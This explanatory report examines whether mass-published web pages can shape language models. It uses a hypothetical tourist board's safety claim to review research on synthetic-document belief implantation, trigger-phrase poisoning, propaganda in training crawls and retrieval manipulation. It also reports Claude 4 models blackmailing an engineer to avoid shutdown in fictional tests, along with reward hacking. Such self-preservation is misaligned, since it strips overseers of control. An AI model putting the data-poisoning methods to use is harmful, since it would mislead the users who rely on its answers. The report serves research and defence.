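The tourist board's third aim is for a model to act as if Lake Tessary is safe, for example by suggesting a swim when a family asks for holiday ideas. The best evidence on this comes from AI developers and safety researchers, who deliberately change models' beliefs and measure how far the change extends.

### Documents that take a claim for granted

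Researchers who want to change what a model believes usually use synthetic document fine-tuning. They first describe, in a few paragraphs, a world in which some claim is true. A language model then lists kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, proposes specific documents of each kind, and writes them. The researchers then train a second model on these documents as if they were ordinary web pages. If the claim is that cakes bake at 450 °F, rather than the usual 350 °F, a recipe column, a catering textbook and an oven manual might all give 450 °F as the standard temperature.

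Researchers at Anthropic described the method in 2025 and reported that it worked for all but the most implausible claims. Models trained on false information about hazardous subjects almost always gave the false version, even when users tried to trick them into revealing the true one.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models believe a claim or only repeat it. In most of their tests, they taught Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 one false fact at a time, using 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent news to an inverse cube law of gravity.

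The study measured depth of belief in three ways. The first was generality, whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second was robustness, whether the model keeps its belief after a warning that its training included something false, or through a four-turn debate with another model. The third was whether the model's internal representation of the fact resembles those of true statements.

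The trained models did well on generality and robustness except with the most absurd facts, and in debates they often tried to persuade their opponent. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. An ordinary truth classifier applied to the models' internal states classified most of the false facts as true. A stricter classifier, tested on a smaller model, identified most of them as false, but none of those about events after the model's original training data ended. The Lake Tessary claim is probably also easy for a model to accept, since it is plausible and the model may have read little or nothing against it.

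Slocum and colleagues also put the facts in the model's instructions instead of training it on them. The model used the facts in its work but often gave them up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness even in models trained to accept facts from a prompt. A page that reaches a chatbot through retrieval may have a similarly shallow effect, though neither study tested that.

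### Variety against repetition

In the most useful comparison for the notice, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed their variety by varying how many different instructions they gave the model that wrote them. At the low end, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the original description.

Variety made little difference when the researchers asked the model directly about the fact, but it greatly improved results when the model had to apply the fact. A thousand paraphrases of the notice might therefore work about as well as a thousand varied pages for getting the model to say "yes" when asked if the lake is safe, but less well for getting it to recommend the lake to a family. This fits the finding by Lee, Huang and colleagues that, for knowledge, auxiliary views helped models draw inferences while paraphrases barely helped.

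With the amount of training held constant, 2,000 varied documents seen 20 times each worked about as well as 40,000 seen once, at least for the more plausible facts. For one absurd claim, repeating the smaller set lowered the share of answers that agreed with it from 80% to 50%. Having many kinds of text seems to matter more than having many separate texts, unless the claim is hard to accept.

Some researchers who generate such collections deduplicate them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) generated 10,000 documents about each of several animals, then dropped near-duplicates and documents that opened with the same words as others, to keep the text as diverse as possible.

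The apparent authority of the documents hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and belief stayed about the same. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly had a much larger effect. A forum reply about Lake Tessary might therefore affect a model in training as much as a newspaper item, although a quality filter may well treat them differently.

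Models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports good recall of an invented fact after about a million tokens. It also reports that the exact training settings had little effect as long as the number of tokens per fact and the total change to the parameters stayed the same. The thousand varied pages about Lake Tessary contain about 270,000 tokens.

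### Reading about AI and behaving like one

Just as a false belief about cakes changes the recipes a model writes, a belief about how AI systems behave might change how the model itself behaves, because a chatbot is a language model that produces the words of an AI assistant. Some researchers therefore worry that stories of treacherous AI could make models misaligned, meaning that they act against what their developers and users intend.

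In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens of general text. For two of the models, they added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations in one model's data and badly in the other's. The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. For another model, they instead removed most existing discussion of AI.

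The test questions each described a situation and offered the model a good and a bad course of action. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 situations drawn from articles, with about 2,800 documents of each type per situation. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents. These are the shares of bad choices before any further training:

| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
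|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI changed the model's behavior even in situations the documents didn't describe. Documents about badly behaved AI had no such wider effect, so not every message changes behavior beyond its own examples.

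All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, although its documents would suggest the opposite.

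OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* considers the same hypothesis. In most settings, documents about badly behaved AI reportedly improved the model's behavior as much as documents about well-behaved AI did. The documents may work partly by making a subject familiar to the model, so that later training can push the model in whatever direction the developer chooses. If so, a publisher who fills the web with one opinion about a subject may partly be preparing models to learn the developer's opinion of it.

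Tice and colleagues found that adding 500 million tokens of text about well-behaved AI at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well as spreading about ten times that amount throughout. After fine-tuning, the model given the text at the end made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model.

The study is limited because it tested models on choosing between two written options, which is very different from carrying out a task. Its later training also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

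### Which documents carried over in Claude

Anthropic has run related experiments, which included reinforcement learning, on its commercial models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent such actions and also improve behavior in quite different situations.

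Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI always declined to do wrong lowered its rate of harmful actions, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%, even though the conversations closely resembled the tests. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the conversations also explained its values, and to about 1% with more conversations of this kind.

A much smaller set of conversations worked just as well. In these, the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas and was never in one itself. The set contained 3 million tokens, about 1/28 as many as the largest set that imitated the tests. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its conduct.

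Training on documents that weren't aimed at the tests also improved the model's behavior on them. The researchers wrote varied documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut harmful actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

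Models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less, so the training had changed their behavior as well as what they could recite. But the models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Similarly, a model might state the tourist board's view accurately but give a different one when asked for its own.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the original misconduct came largely from the pretraining data, which included many science fiction stories about dangerous AI. If they are right, thousands of differently worded texts by unrelated writers shaped the model's conduct without anyone planning it.

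### How easily later training undoes the effect

Documents seem to work best when later training agrees with them or leaves open a question they address. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained different models on different documents about the values they should hold, then fine-tuned them all in the same way. The models could adopt different values depending on the earlier documents.

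In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training conflicts with the documents a model was trained on. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an imaginary shipping trade. In one set, dispatchers followed a charter of fair rules, and in another, they maximised profit. The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice.

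After 190 million tokens about the charter, the largest model followed it in 90% of new cases where fairness and profit conflicted. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, and the model followed the charter in only 13% of cases. It retained its knowledge of the rules, and its answers expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, so they had become a poor guide to its actions.

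The documents also only partly taught the rules that fine-tuning left out. Fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven rules. The charter documents included examples of models following the other two, and they raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. These gains shrank when the team replaced the examples with the same amount of general description.

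*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a failure with about as much text. Models that learn to reward hack (getting good scores by exploiting flaws in the grading) sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. To try to break that link, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good conduct, but the documents didn't protect the model.

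These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with training that either supported the same values or covered mostly unrelated tasks. For the tourist board, these results suggest that a developer who trains a chatbot to be careful about health risks could override a thousand pages about Lake Tessary without knowing the pages exist.

### Number of documents or share of the collection

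The experiments on belief and conduct all used far more text than a typical publisher could produce. Whether a small publisher could influence a model depends partly on whether the effect comes from the number of documents with a message or from their share of the training data. If share matters, influence becomes harder as training collections grow.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied one narrow kind of influence in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They tried to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the pretraining data.

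Success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This was an automatic response to a trigger, not a change of belief. Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. In a related experiment, the trigger made the model switch languages, and further training on ordinary text gradually weakened that response.

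Unlike learning a trigger, adopting a belief may also depend on competing claims in the training data. Presumably almost nothing else in that data taught the models how to respond to the trigger phrase, but a claim about Lake Tessary may have to compete with a laboratory's report on bacteria. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that when claims conflict, the one a model adopts depends partly on how often each occurs. The claim's share of documents about the lake would then matter, rather than its share of the whole collection. A thousand pages could be most of what is written about an obscure lake but a small fraction of what is written about a famous one.

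Forgetting is another reason for caution. In the largest of these training runs, 250 documents spread over 260 billion tokens were about a billion tokens apart, far below Chang and colleagues' rough forgetting limit of 100 billion. In a collection of 15 trillion tokens, they would be 60 billion apart, much closer to that limit. A fixed number of documents might therefore be enough only up to some collection size. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed amount of text is enough to influence behavior.

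### From a developer's experiment to the open web

The main objection to applying these results to web publishing is that a developer controls the dose, the timing and the weighting. A developer also gives the documents straight to the model, so they never have to get through crawling, quality filters and deduplication. The difference in dose alone is enormous:

| Text | Tokens with the message | Share of the text in that stage of training |
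|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, one false fact | 20 million | about half |
| Baines and colleagues, the charter | 190 million | about half |
| Tice and colleagues, well-behaved AI | 5.5 billion | about 1% |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents, largest model | 420,000 | 0.00016% |
| 1,000 pages about Lake Tessary in JD.com's collection | 270,000 | 0.0000013% |

Even the 1% that Tice and colleagues added is about 770,000 times the share that the Lake Tessary pages would have. The only experiment with a comparable amount of text didn't test belief.

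Slocum and colleagues' experiment also differs from web publishing in timing. They trained on their documents last, so no later training could overwrite them. Web pages enter during pretraining, before the model trains on a great deal of other text and goes through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Some evidence does come from text that people published for their own reasons. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from ordinary web data, the model's rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 31%. The removed text had already passed through crawling and filtering, and nobody had given it extra weight to change the model's behaviour. But it made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, about nine times the share of synthetic text in either of the other models, and very many people had written it. The result is better evidence for the influence of a whole society's writing than for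 the influence of one organised publisher.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that about 150,000 transcripts from a single safety experiment ended up in the model's pretraining data. Researchers had published the transcripts, which involved a fictional chicken company. An early version of the model sometimes wrote as though the company had helped to train it, mostly when a prompt used the experiment's unusual formatting or raised animal welfare.

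Anthropic's engineers largely removed the habit with further training, and after several small tests they thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's conduct more broadly. Published text from one source can therefore reach a leading company's model in bulk and affect its behavior. In this case the effect was closer to recall than to a general change in belief, and it was noticeable enough for Anthropic to find and correct.

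Deduplication is the weakest part of the objection when the documents are varied, because comparing their wording would remove almost none of them. Dose, timing and later training remain serious obstacles.

An experiment that starts from the raw crawl could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would add pages making a claim about an invented subject to a crawl snapshot, process everything with an open pipeline such as Olmo 3's, and train models on the output. They would compare identical copies, paraphrases and varied kinds of text, with and without other pages that contradict the claim. Counting the added pages that remain after processing would separate the pipeline's effect from that of training. Adding the same number of pages to a larger collection would show whether belief depends on their number or their share of the collection. Finally, after ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers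 would ask questions that never mention the claim, such as where to take two children for a day by the water, and check whether the pages had changed the models' advice.

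## Reposted and rewritten propaganda in web crawls

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish very little original writing. Their software reposts material from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels, and translates much of it into other languages. Researchers reported up to 23,000 articles a day in 2025. The operators almost certainly want to influence the output of language models, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

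The network combines mass reposting with mass rewording, so its articles range from plain copies to texts that only share a message:

| What the network publishes | Kind of copy | Effect of comparing wording |
|---|---|---|
| A state-media article in the original Russian, under a new headline | Exact passage | Usually finds it, if the pipeline compares the two pages |
| One translation on two of the network's sites | Near-duplicate | Usually finds it, on the same condition |
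| One article in English, German and Portuguese | Semantic duplicate | Keeps every language version |
| Two articles that use different events to make the same claim | Not a copy | Keeps both |

The number of articles is therefore a poor guide to the number of distinct texts. If the network published every item in 20 languages, 23,000 articles a day would come from 1,150 originals. A pipeline that compares wording one language at a time would keep all 20 versions. Deduplication also keeps a repost if it is the only version in the crawl, for instance because the crawler never saved the original Telegram post.

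### How many pages Common Crawl saved

The whole Common Crawl archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the directory of pages that the site publishes for crawlers, and suggests that Common Crawl had begun to give the site higher priority. Even so, the site added pages much faster than the crawler saved them.

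The 40,000 English Pravda articles are fewer than the entire network published in two days at its reported peak. Common Crawl saves about two billion pages a month, or roughly 25 billion over that year, so these articles made up about one page in 600,000.

DFRLab nevertheless expects them to skew future models' output on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and expects a stronger effect in languages with less training text. The audit didn't test either prediction. The articles compete with an enormous amount of other text on a subject as widely covered as the war in Ukraine, but they could be most of a model's training text on a rumour that nobody else has written about.

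Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* gives much larger numbers. Brandizzi, who worked on the multilingual model Teuken, searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 web domains associated with the network. The search found 3,783 documents from 2013, 879,992 from 2020 and 1,966,501 from 2024.

The early figures suggest that the search caught many documents from outside the network. The English Pravda site has been growing only since 2023, yet the count for 2020 is close to 900,000. About two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak, and each of those languages has a well-known ordinary newspaper with "Pravda" in its name. The post doesn't say whether the list of domains includes them. Brandizzi also compared the documents' embeddings with those of typical propaganda phrases and classed only 2.68% as hardcore propaganda. If that share held for 2024, it would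 be about 53,000 documents. The analysis leaves out English because including it would have taken too much computing, so the count can't be checked against DFRLab's.

The same doubt affects a second finding. In Nemotron, a filtered training dataset from NVIDIA, Brandizzi found 30 matching documents per million in the high-quality part and two per million in the low-quality part. The post suggests that quality filters struggle to recognise subtle propaganda. If the domain list includes real newspapers, a simpler explanation is that the filters favour edited news.

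### Two texts that a model could recite

Finding a page in a crawl doesn't show that a developer trained on it. To look for evidence of training, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The researchers used the base version, which hadn't gone through the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot and can hide memorized text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so they had to use older propaganda.

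One test used a January 2023 article in which RT, a Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, which DFRLab thinks is the likely reason.

Deduplication complicates that explanation. FineWeb includes only five Common Crawl snapshots from 2023, according to the list in Li and colleagues' study of state media, so some of the 17 captures must come from the same snapshot. Meta kept one version per address across its whole dataset, so if all 17 captures had the same address, only one would have survived. If they had different addresses, Meta's search for near-duplicates should have removed most of the extra copies.

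The model's recall could come from copies on other websites, which may have reposted the article or quoted long parts of it. A count of the RT page's captures would miss those copies. Meta may also have given news a high weight. The model also has about 67 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-Neo model that Carlini and colleagues tested, and larger models memorize more from the same number of exposures. A single article can't show which of these mattered, and DFRLab doesn't report how many other RT articles it tried.

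The second text was a press release from CGTN, the international channel of China's state television. It advertised a documentary about the Iraq War and came out twenty years after the invasion, shortly before President Biden hosted a summit on democracy in March 2023. The model reproduced this text almost word for word too, including the documentary's title.

A syndicated press release is the closest real counterpart to the Lake Tessary notice, since the sender wants many sites to carry the same text. The result shows that such a text can get through a large company's pipeline and be memorized by a model. But DFRLab doesn't say how many sites carried it, so we can't tell whether ten copies would have worked as well as a thousand. The researchers also don't mention running the same openings through a model trained on other text, which is how Carlini and colleagues ruled out lucky guesses.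 Guessing could explain some of a press release's stock wording, but it is a poor explanation for the company phone numbers and web addresses that the model also recalled from other releases.

### Ten thousand pages and no trace

DFRLab ran the same test on RRN, a website belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023, hundreds of times the number of captures of the RT article. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any RRN text.

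The comparison is less surprising if the 10,000 pages were mostly different articles. Li and colleagues list an earlier research dataset of about 14,000 articles in seven languages from RRN and one other propaganda site, so RRN evidently published thousands of separate texts. Each may have been captured only once or twice. Recall of a text depends on the number of exposures to that text, not on the site's total number of pages.

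DFRLab rightly concludes that archiving by Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model trains on a page, but this test can't show what happened to RRN's articles. Meta may have blocked the site, a quality filter may have rejected the articles, or deduplication may have removed them. Or the model may have trained on all of them without memorizing any, which is the usual outcome for a text seen once or twice. It might still have picked up some of their claims.

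Glassbridge failed at an earlier stage, when its sites were crawled. The group, which Google's threat analysts identified in 2024, consists of Chinese public relations firms that present state-media stories as the work of independent news sites. DFRLab checked several of the sites' pages in Common Crawl's archive and found no article text in any, because the sites load articles with a script and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. The crawler saved press releases on the same sites normally because they didn't depend on scripts.

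The success of these campaigns thus varied a great deal, often for reasons that had nothing to do with how many pages they published.

### The same article in thirty newspapers

Chinese newspapers provide a larger test of identical copies. The Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies write articles and require newspapers to print them. SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford research brief, reports that these scripted articles appear in 80% of Party newspapers almost every day, and that newspapers increasingly reprint them word for word.

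Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested whether five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorized such articles. They selected 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 of no more than 46 newspapers had printed on the same day. From each article they took three consecutive sentences at random, gave a model the first half, and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a continuation as recalled if changing it into the original took fewer edits than 40% of its length. This is much more lenient than the exact match that Carlini and colleagues required.

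The five models recalled a passage 50 times in about 32,500 attempts (6,499 passages for each model), or about once in every 650. Claude 3 Opus accounted for 26 of the 50, GPT-3.5 for ten, GPT-4o for nine, GPT-4 for four and Claude 3 Sonnet for one.

Some of those successes may not reflect the article in question. The recalled passages include President Xi Jinping's condolence messages after a plane crash in Moscow and after the explosion in Beirut. Both use almost the same sentences, with the event changed, so a model could complete either one after training on other condolence messages.

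This is the best real-world evidence that printing one text in many places does little to increase word-for-word recall, but it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Waight and colleagues designed the test to show that the models had trained on some full articles, and they warn against reading it as an estimate of how many. The 6,499 articles belong to only 1,788 groups of similar texts. The Claude models often refused to continue a passage, which lowers their totals. The main weakness is that nobody knows how many copies of each article were on the web. Some newspapers may have put nothing online that a crawler could reach, and popular news portals also carried scripted articles. SCCEI reports that about 10% of homepage articles on the portal Sina.com were scripted between 2012 and 2019.

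### Stock phrases in thousands of different documents

State media wording is much easier to find by searching for shared phrases than for whole articles. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection that its builders had already deduplicated. They compared its 189 million documents with two sets of state-coordinated text, the scripted newspaper articles and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi's political thought. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared substantial wording with at least one of these articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

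Most of the matches were documents that overlapped with state media only in some sections, and many were web pages that combined several unrelated items. A document counted as a match if its cosine similarity to a state media text, based on the five-word sequences in both, was at least 0.2. Two human readers checked a sample of pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text had copied from the other or both had copied from a common source, and the other reader put the figure at 95%.

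Ordinary deduplication would almost never link two documents that share only a fifth of their shingles. If both contain the same number of distinct shingles, their Jaccard similarity is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. At FineWeb's MinHash setting, the chance of a match is about one in three million. Many political set phrases are also shorter than the 50-token passages that Lee and colleagues removed.

To test recall of these phrases, Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word sequences that were both common in state-coordinated text and distinctive of it. One began "Guided by Xi Jinping's Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era". Given the first ten words, the five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the sequences. They completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web at similar or lower rates.

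Those rates are at least 20 times the overall rate for the three-sentence passages. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the researchers chose the phrases for being common and the passages at random, and a longer continuation has more room for errors. Still, the difference fits the research on near-copies. If 30 newspapers print the same article on one day, deduplication may reduce the 30 copies to one or two. But a set phrase can recur in thousands of otherwise different documents, and a pipeline that compares whole documents keeps nearly all of them.

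In a 2026 blog post, Messing, a member of the same team, reports repeating the phrase test on current models and finding that they completed the phrases at much higher rates than the models in the original paper.

### How much state media there is

Li and colleagues measured state media by source instead of wording. In October 2026 they released a dataset of 118 million pages from state and public media in 136 countries and 114 languages, all taken from FineWeb and FineWeb2. It includes both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Keeping one page per URL would reduce the dataset to 58 million pages.

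Almost all the repeats were the same pages captured again. The team compared 3,000 articles with another copy from the same URL. In 59% of cases the text was identical, and in the rest only headers, footers or layout differed. State media therefore gains extra copies mainly by leaving articles online, as expected from the comparison of FineWeb's scope rules.

In the English data, state and public media together made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of each snapshot. The proportion of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last part of this rise to publishers blocking crawlers. From late 2024, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less.

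State media's share is much higher in languages with little web text. State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. For Chinese it was only 0.2%, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching wording in CulturaX. The two teams used different collections and definitions, but much of the gap probably comes from state media wording that appears on other websites. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news domain.

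### From phrases to answers

To test whether state media changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one version on articles the government had scripted, another on state-controlled news about similar topics that it had not scripted, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned all versions the same way on English instructions.

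The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy, while the version trained on web pages called it an autocratic state.

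The number of articles, 6,400, is within the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a false belief. The experiment also has the same limitation as theirs, because the model trained on the articles last, with nothing else mixed in. Waight and colleagues say that the experiment shows a plausible mechanism, but that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

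The study doesn't settle whether copies or varied texts work better, because the scripted collection covered many subjects but also included multiple newspapers' versions of the same article. The team suspects that an institution influences models most when it publishes a lot, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language with few other sources. The suspected benefit of consistent phrasing seems to contradict the premise that models learn a claim better from differently worded texts.

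The two ideas may be compatible. In Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, the model learned best when a person's name stayed the same and everything around it varied. A set phrase that occurs in reports on farming, floods and party meetings also stays the same while the text around it varies. But the scripted articles differed from the other news in content as well as phrasing, so it is not yet known how much the phrasing contributed. Training one model on the scripted articles and another on rewritten versions of them would help to find out.

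Commercial models show a pattern that fits the experiment. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions about China to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Nine raters who didn't know which language each answer came from found the Chinese answers more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. The figure was 52.8%, close to chance, for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models answering in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. A newer version of this test, published on the politics website Good Authority, showed the same pattern with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries.

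These comparisons can't isolate the effect of state articles. Governments that publish praise also censor criticism, and people who write in different languages may hold different views for other reasons. The influence also comes from a government that controls much of a country's press for years. A publisher with one message and 1,000 websites produces a far smaller share of what people write about a subject.

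### Removing sources and topics

According to DFRLab, a developer can remove propaganda from a trained model only by retraining it from scratch. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic largely removed the influence of the fictional chicken company from Claude Opus 4 with further training. But Anthropic's engineers knew to do this because they had noticed the model behaving oddly, and a slight political slant is harder to notice. Filtering the text before training avoids the problem.

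*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered propaganda out of the training data for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. The engineers first blocked whole web domains linked to propaganda, using public lists of sites that European authorities have restricted. A domain block removes every page on a site, whether it is an exact copy, a paraphrase or a translation.

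Blocking missed a lot of material on other sites. The engineers still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian content in the remaining Russian text. They used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics, based on which words tend to occur together, and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

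The topic filter also works regardless of wording, but it can't distinguish propaganda from reporting that contradicts it. A Russian journalist's investigation of war crimes uses the same vocabulary as a state broadcaster's denial, so the filter would probably remove both. The model would then learn less about these subjects in Russian, from any point of view. The equivalent for the Lake Tessary notice would be to delete everything about swimming in lakes, including the laboratory's report on bacteria.

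Tilde's deduplication was less thorough in English than in most other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues ran a tool that removes a paragraph if more than half of its five-word sequences have already appeared. They applied it to the full collection in most languages, but only within each source for French and German. The English collection was too large, so they relied on whatever deduplication the builders of each source dataset had done. A press release included in several of those datasets could therefore appear in the training text several times.

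### Chatbots that search the web

The most widely reported evidence about the Pravda network concerns retrieval. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputes that account. On 22 April 2025, the study put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim. Most of the others described the claim as unverified, linked it to disinformation, or presented it as one side of conflicting reports.

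The researchers think the cause is a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, five matched very specific Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known false claims that news organisations had already debunked. The NewsGuard questions produced 14 of the citations and the specific stories produced 20. The chatbots used good sources when they existed, and the well-known claims produced none of the citations.

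They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. But their own study is small, with 416 answers to just 13 questions, and nearly all the Pravda citations came from one chatbot, Copilot. A data void doesn't rule out manipulation either, because a publisher can create one by inventing a story that newspapers have no reason to cover, then fill it with its own pages.

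Neither result is much evidence about training. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has fetched it while answering, and would do so even if its training text contained nothing from the network. A false answer with no citation could come from training, from a page the chatbot read but didn't cite, or from a guess. Even a larger sample can't separate these possibilities if the chatbots can search. Researchers would need to ask the same questions with web access switched off, and ideally compare models trained before and after the pages appeared.

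Li and colleagues controlled what the models retrieved, which makes the effect clearer. They asked four models 720 questions about disputed territories and supplied them with pages from state media. In eight of 16 tests, these pages reduced the models' agreement with Wikipedia about who controls a territory, and in two they raised it. Supplying pages from Wikipedia raised agreement in seven of eight tests. The models answered more consistently across languages when given pages from every country with a claim than when given pages from only one. As in the data-void study, the effect depended heavily on which other sources were available.

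Copies and rewordings also differ in value in search. In training, each copy that survives deduplication adds an exposure. A chatbot that searches reads only a few pages, and one can be enough to change its answer. Search engines are designed to show only one version of a page, so 1,000 copies of the Lake Tessary notice may take up only one place in the results. The extra copies help mainly if some of the sites are offline or blocked. But if the search tool fails to merge them, three copies of one notice may look like three sources that agree.

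Differently worded pages can reach more users because each may match a different question. The school's advice might come up when a parent asks about children and open water, and the swimmer's post when someone asks where to go on a hot weekend. None of these pages changes the model itself, so the next answer can be different if the developer blocks the sites or a newspaper publishes the laboratory's bacteria results.
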